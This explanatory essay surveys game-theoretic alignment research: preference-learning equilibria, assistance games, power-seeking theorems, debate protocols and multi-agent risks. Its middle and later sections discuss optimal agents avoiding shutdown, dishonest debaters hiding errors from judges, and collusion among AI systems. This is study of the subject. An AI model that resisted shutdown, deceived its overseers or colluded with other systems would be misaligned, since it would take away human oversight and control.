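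Halpern and colleagues report a result that supports the equilibrium without relying on an opponent. They suppose that each rater has their own rewards and chooses between replies according to the Bradley–Terry model, with a number η measuring how reliably raters choose the reply they value more. They then divide the highest possible average reward by the average that a training method achieves. For large η, this ratio is at most about η/2 for the equilibrium, and no method that sees only anonymous comparisons can guarantee a much lower one. This is a worst-case result, so another method may do better on typical preferences.

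The players can also move in turn. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* describes a method in which a leader gives a reply and a follower sees it and tries to produce a better one. In the example with A, B and C, the follower would answer A with C, B with A, and C with B. The leader does best by always giving C, which loses 60% of the time, compared with 70% for A and 90% for B. As in other turn-based zero-sum games, the leader has no reason to randomise. The follower is also useful in practice because it learns to improve on a first draft.

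The equilibrium can also exclude replies that a minority prefers. If 51% of raters prefer one reply and 49% prefer another, the equilibrium policy always gives the first. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes population-proportional alignment, which aims to reflect the sizes of the groups that hold different preferences. Here, a fully proportional policy would give the second reply 49% of the time. Raters would prefer the equilibrium policy to this one, but only by 50.5% to 49.5%.

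### What a user sees

The equilibrium's guarantee applies before the model draws its reply. A user sees only one reply, and in a cycle there is always another that most raters prefer. If the model answers A, for example, 70% of raters would rather have C. On average across the equilibrium's three possible replies, 70% of raters would prefer the strongest alternative to the reply given. If the model always answered C, that share would be 60%. A developer who cares most about how each reply compares with its strongest alternative may therefore prefer a deterministic policy.

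Randomising can also give two people conflicting answers to the same question, without either knowing that the model could have answered differently. This may be welcome for a poem but not for medical advice. Halpern and colleagues mention other ways to handle disagreement, such as showing several replies together or writing a statement that most people can accept. They also point out that strongly optimising a single reward can make a model repeat a few popular replies, a problem called preference collapse. Sampling from a mixture can help prevent this.

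A developer's choice of sampling temperature can undo the mixture. Many applications use a low temperature, which makes likely words even more likely. If A, B and C are single words, a temperature of 0.5 squares their probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The equilibrium's 14%, 29% and 57% become 5%, 19% and 76%, and a model that always answers B would beat this model 56% of the time. At a temperature of zero, the model always answers C, and B beats it 60% of the time.

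A developer who knows the temperature in advance can correct for it. For a temperature of 0.5, the model should learn to give A, B and C with probabilities of about 23%, 32% and 45%, because sampling squares and rescales these to 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Correcting for temperature is harder with longer replies, because it acts on each word separately. If one answer has many possible wordings and another has only one, lowering the temperature may make the second more likely, even if the model gave both equally often before. The developer would then need to include the sampling method in training, so that the policy used in the game is the one users get.

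## Do alignment results for a single optimal policy carry over to several agents?

Some alignment results for a single optimal policy carry over to several agents, but usually only under an extra assumption about the other agents. An assistant that shares its user's reward still has to know how the user communicates. A theorem about power-seeking has to specify a policy for every other agent, because an agent's power depends on what the others do. Debate, in which two models argue before a judge, depends on training reaching the right equilibrium, unless an honest policy is best whatever the opponent does.

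### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that a robot should maximise the human's reward while remaining uncertain what that reward is. For example, a robot that infers from watching people in the morning that they want coffee should make it for them, not want coffee itself. The paper's model, now usually called an assistance game, is a Markov game in which a human and a robot always receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ, and both see the state and each other's actions. The robot therefore has a reason to learn θ, and the human to teach it, although the designer does not directly reward learning or teaching.

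To find the best pair of policies, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ. The coordinator then uses the human's action to update the probabilities of the possible values of θ. This is a single-agent problem with a partly hidden state. As with the earlier object in one of two rooms, the probabilities can serve as the state of a fully observed MDP, which has a deterministic optimal policy. So there is an optimal pair in which neither the human nor the robot randomises. The robot's action depends only on the state and its beliefs about θ, while the human's also depends on θ.

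In one example, the human makes two items, which can be paperclips or staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot at first considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. If θ is 0.49, a human who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would infer a preference for staples and make 90 more, for a total reward of 46.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51. Under the best pair of policies, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

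But the robot has to read the human's actions as the human intends. Suppose both follow another convention, in which making one of each means "make 90 staples" and making two staples means "make 50 of each". Neither gains by departing from it alone, and their average reward is 69.0, compared with 69.3 for the best pair. They can lose reward if each follows a different convention. For example, if a human with θ = 0.1 makes two staples to ask for more staples, and the robot reads this as "make 50 of each", the total reward is 51.8 instead of 82.8.

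Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their reduction assumes the designer can program both the human and the robot, and they leave the coordination problem for future work. They tested teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions. The robot learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from demonstrations that maximized reward. The humans were also simulated, so the test doesn't show which conventions people use.

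Later work makes assistance games easier to solve. The number of rules the coordinator can choose from grows exponentially with the number of possible values of θ. With three human actions and ten values of θ, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential growth by using the fact that the human knows everything the robot knows. The method also works for humans who aren't perfectly rational, though the robot then needs a good model of how they behave. *AssistanceZero* (2025) studies an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward parameters, where a few earlier studies had around ten or fewer. Neither advance removes the need for a shared convention.

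### Several humans with different rewards

When a robot serves several people who want different things, the players no longer share a reward, so there may be no policy profile that is best for everyone. The designer can make the robot maximise the sum of the people's rewards, but each person may then gain by misleading it.

Suppose the robot in the office-supplies example asks two people for their θ and maximises their total reward. The first person's θ is 0.6 and the second's is 0.3. If both are honest, the robot makes 50 of each item and each person gets 50. But if the first claims a θ of 1, the robot makes 90 paperclips, which gives the first person 54 and the second 27. The second can respond by claiming a θ of 0, and the robot goes back to making 50 of each. The false claims do no harm here because the robot makes the same items as it would if both were honest. But if the second person's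 θ were really 0.1, making 90 staples would give a total reward of 117, and the same false claims would still lead the robot to make 50 of each, for a total of 100.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) connects this problem to impossibility theorems about voting. One of them, Gibbard's theorem, covers any deterministic procedure with at least three possible outcomes in which no single person has full control. Under any such procedure, there is at least one situation where a participant's best move depends on what the others do, so the designer can't count on everyone being straightforward.

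Fickinger and colleagues try to discourage lying by having people show their preferences through work that also earns them reward, so that misleading work earns them less. In the example, exaggerating gains the first person 4, so they would stop if the misleading work reduced their earnings by more than 4. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms*, a follow-up by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), shows that people reveal their preferences if they earn a large enough share of the reward themselves. This condition is least likely to hold when a very capable machine does most of the work.

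### Theorems about power-seeking

An agent that has been switched off can't pursue any goal, so staying on seems useful whatever the agent wants. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that the same action is optimal for many different goals. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of it for MDPs without random transitions.

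Suppose an agent chooses one of four rooms to stay in forever, and in one of them it is switched off. If the rewards for the rooms are independent draws from the same distribution, each room is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is optimal for three quarters of reward functions. In an example from Turner and colleagues with more places to end up, staying on is optimal for 10/11 of them.

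A later argument doesn't need a probability distribution. It considers every way of reassigning a reward function's numbers to the rooms. Whenever the "off" room has the highest number, swapping that number with the number of one particular other room makes staying on optimal. This pairs each assignment that favours being switched off with a different one that favours staying on, so at least half favour staying on. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses symmetries of this kind to prove the claim in its title. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raise the bound from a half to three quarters in one example by using more of the environment's symmetries.

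Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as its average optimal return over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can't change. If each reward is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, an agent that can go straight to one permanent room has a power of ½. With two rooms it has ⅔, and with three it has ¾, because it can pick the room with the highest reward.

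These results are about what is optimal for most reward functions, but designers don't choose rewards at random, and trained agents are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues acknowledged both points in 2019, and noted that a suitable distribution of rewards could make any part of an environment attractive. In 2023, Turner added a note to his post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, saying that its narrow technical claims were correct but that it was "practically irrelevant to alignment". He now thinks that reward shapes what an agent learns during training and doesn't necessarily become its goal. His work with Tadepalli addresses part of this objection by covering decision-makers that aren't optimal, as long as changing their parameters can redirect them towards different outcomes.

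Philosophers have questioned how much the theorems establish. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the theorems nor the leading informal argument supports a version of instrumental convergence strong enough to show an existential risk. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but points out that an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give, which limits what the claim can predict.

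### Power when other agents also act

In the counting argument, the agent's reward changes while its environment stays the same. This may be impossible when the environment includes other agents, because their equilibrium policies can depend on the agent's reward. In the inspection game, for example, doubling the agent's gain from cheating doubles how often the overseer checks.

Other agents can also remove the advantage of having more options. Suppose one door leads to a single room and another leads to a hall with three rooms. An agent on its own prefers the hall for three quarters of reward functions. If a guard locks the same two rooms whenever the agent enters the hall, each door leads to only one open room, and the agent prefers the hall for only half of reward functions.

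Stavrianos, working with Turner in 2021, proposed a definition of power for one-shot games. Each agent draws its reward function at random, and the others follow a given profile σ₋ᵢ. The agent's power is the average of the most it could then earn:

POWERᵢ(σ) = E[ maxₐ uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ) ]

If the agents' rewards always add up to a constant c, their powers add up to at least c, and to exactly c only at a Nash equilibrium. This is because each agent's best response earns at least as much as its current policy, and the current policies earn c in total. In matching pennies, c is zero. If both players always show heads, Player 1 wins a dollar and Player 2 could win one by switching to tails, so each has a power of 1. If both toss fair coins, each has a power of zero.

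Stavrianos takes this as a sign that power becomes scarcer as agents become more capable. But the amount by which total power exceeds c is only what the agents could gain by correcting their mistakes one at a time. Better play removes those gains without reducing the agents' total reward. The formula for an agent's power also leaves out that agent's own policy, so the definition can't describe an agent seeking power. Doing so would require several states, and Stavrianos planned to extend the definition to cover them.

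He also suspected that agents with identical rewards would each have as much power as in the best possible case. The earlier penalty game is a counterexample. At the equilibrium worth 4, each agent's power is 4, because switching alone would earn it nothing. In the best possible case, its power would be 10. A follow-up post, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, hypothesizes a more general relationship between alignment and scarcity, with opposed and shared rewards as the two extremes.

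In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and Suo (2022) run simulations with several states. They first train a "human" agent in a fixed environment, once for each of many random reward functions. They then freeze its policies and train an "AI" agent to respond optimally to each one. They measure an agent's power in a state as its average return from there, calculated like Turner's measure but with these policies in place of a single agent's optimal ones.

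They placed the agents in a 31-cell maze and gave them unrelated rewards. The table shows the correlation between the agents' powers across all pairs of positions. A negative correlation means that positions giving one agent more power tend to give the other less.

| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

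Blocking each other reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents, because both preferred not to be next to each other, but increased it between far-sighted agents, because the AI could trap the human in a dead end. The AI quite suddenly began to value this option as γ rose above 0.9.

Harris and Suo conclude that agents with unrelated goals are in conflict by default, but some of this conflict comes from how they assigned the rewards. Each reward function gives a separate random number to every pair of positions, so the human's reward depends on where the AI stands even when the two agents can't block each other. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, the correlations in the first column would be zero.

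The human's policy is also frozen, so the human's power measures how well an outdated policy performs, not how well the human could do by responding to the AI. The AI has the same advantage as Littman's soccer challengers, which trained against frozen opponents. If both agents could adapt, we would need to choose an equilibrium before calculating either agent's power, and different equilibria could give different values.

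### Debate between models

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two models to debate in front of a human judge, with the judge's verdict as the reward. Suppose Alice defends an answer and Bob attacks it. Alice splits her answer into smaller claims, Bob picks one that he says is false, and Alice splits that claim in turn. Eventually they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check. If Alice's answer is wrong, Bob can keep picking false claims until they reach one that the judge will reject.

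Debate is a turn-based zero-sum game, so if the debaters see all of each other's moves, both have deterministic optimal policies. The original guarantee assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, because a debater has to know which of its opponent's claims is false. In 2020, Beth Barnes described obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater makes a long argument containing an error that the opponent can't find in a reasonable time.

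*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes Bob's task to estimating the probability that each claim is true. Its guarantee applies at a Stackelberg equilibrium, where one player commits to a policy and the other responds, as when the overseer committed to a checking rate. Alice then answers correctly with probability at least 1 − 5ε, or 90% if ε is 0.02. This holds only if the conclusion doesn't depend on a small part of the evidence and the debaters only make claims whose truth they can determine. If no argument meets both conditions, Alice's average payoff falls below a known threshold, so the developer can tell that training hasn't succeeded.

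The newest protocol simplifies Bob's job. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified because most correct papers in the field support it. If she says that two thirds of the papers do and her conclusion is false, at least a quarter of the papers she cites as support don't actually support it. Bob therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of finding an error by checking one of the papers she cites at random. If she says that 50 of 99 papers support it, a single error could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50.

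Li and colleagues measure this difference with fractional block sensitivity, ρ, which is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. Alice loses immediately if ρ is above an agreed limit for any of her arguments. Otherwise, Bob uses a linear program to set the probability of picking each claim, so that he picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ. After d levels of argument, the judge catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

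With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is at least one time in 64, so 293 debates are enough to catch a false answer with 99% probability. If each claim had 99 parts, checking everything would mean judging 970,299 claims. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that can only ask the judge questions can do much better. In this example, such a protocol needs at least 52 questions to be right at least 90% of the time.

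Here the honest critic's policy is mixed, because if Bob always checked the first claim, Alice could put the error in the second. An honest Alice does not need to randomise, because she wins every time if her answer is correct and she can break it down into claims that she can answer and that keep ρ within the limit.

Li and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning that it is best whatever the other does. For Bob, this is only approximately true, and only after enough repetitions. In a single debate against an Alice who always hides her error in the first claim, he would do better to check that claim than to check at random. But once there are enough repetitions that he wins almost every series of debates by checking at random, no other policy can do noticeably better.

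None of these proofs shows that training will find the equilibrium. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) states convergence as a goal of training and asks for a protocol that would let models with realistic computing limits achieve it. Two learners can move away from an equilibrium even in a very small zero-sum game such as matching pennies. A dominant strategy should be easier to learn because neither debater has to keep adjusting to the other, so Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable. But they don't test this, and the incentive to be honest may be weak. In the example above, a dishonest Alice might still have a 63 in 64 chance of winning a single debate, so honesty would raise her chance by less than two percentage points.

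The guarantee also depends on the judge. Li and colleagues treat the judge's answers to the simplest claims as correct by definition, so debate can't fix mistakes the judge makes on them. According to their review, experiments with language models give some evidence that debate helps certain weaker judges check the work of other models.

### When each agent is aligned but the group does badly

Lewis Hammond and colleagues argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that making each AI system safe on its own may not make a group of them safe. They describe three ways a group can fail: the agents may fail to coordinate on a shared goal, come into conflict over different goals, or collude when they are supposed to compete.

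The first two are possible even when each agent does exactly what its user wants. Suppose two companies in a prisoner's dilemma each have an assistant that maximises its own company's reward. Both assistants defect, and each company earns 1 instead of the 3 it would earn if both cooperated. Making the assistants more loyal to their users wouldn't help. Even two agents with the same goal can do badly if they don't trust each other. In the earlier game with actions A and B, for example, both players may play safe and get 3 each instead of 4.

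Collusion is a particular concern for debate because the guarantee assumes that the debaters' interests are opposed. If a false answer benefits both of them outside the debate, Bob may have no reason to expose the error.

One reply is that the assistants in the prisoner's dilemma aren't misaligned. Their users have conflicting interests and might have defected too, so the problem is for laws and contracts to solve. Assistants might make contracts easier to agree on, for instance by promising side payments. This reply works best when the assistants can make binding commitments and check that others keep theirs.

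Another reply is to have every assistant maximise the total reward of all users. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating then raises the total from 5 to 6 if the other assistant cooperates and from 2 to 5 if it defects, so cooperating is the best choice either way. But each company would rather have an assistant that serves only that company, whichever kind its rival has, so the companies face the same prisoner's dilemma when they choose their assistants.
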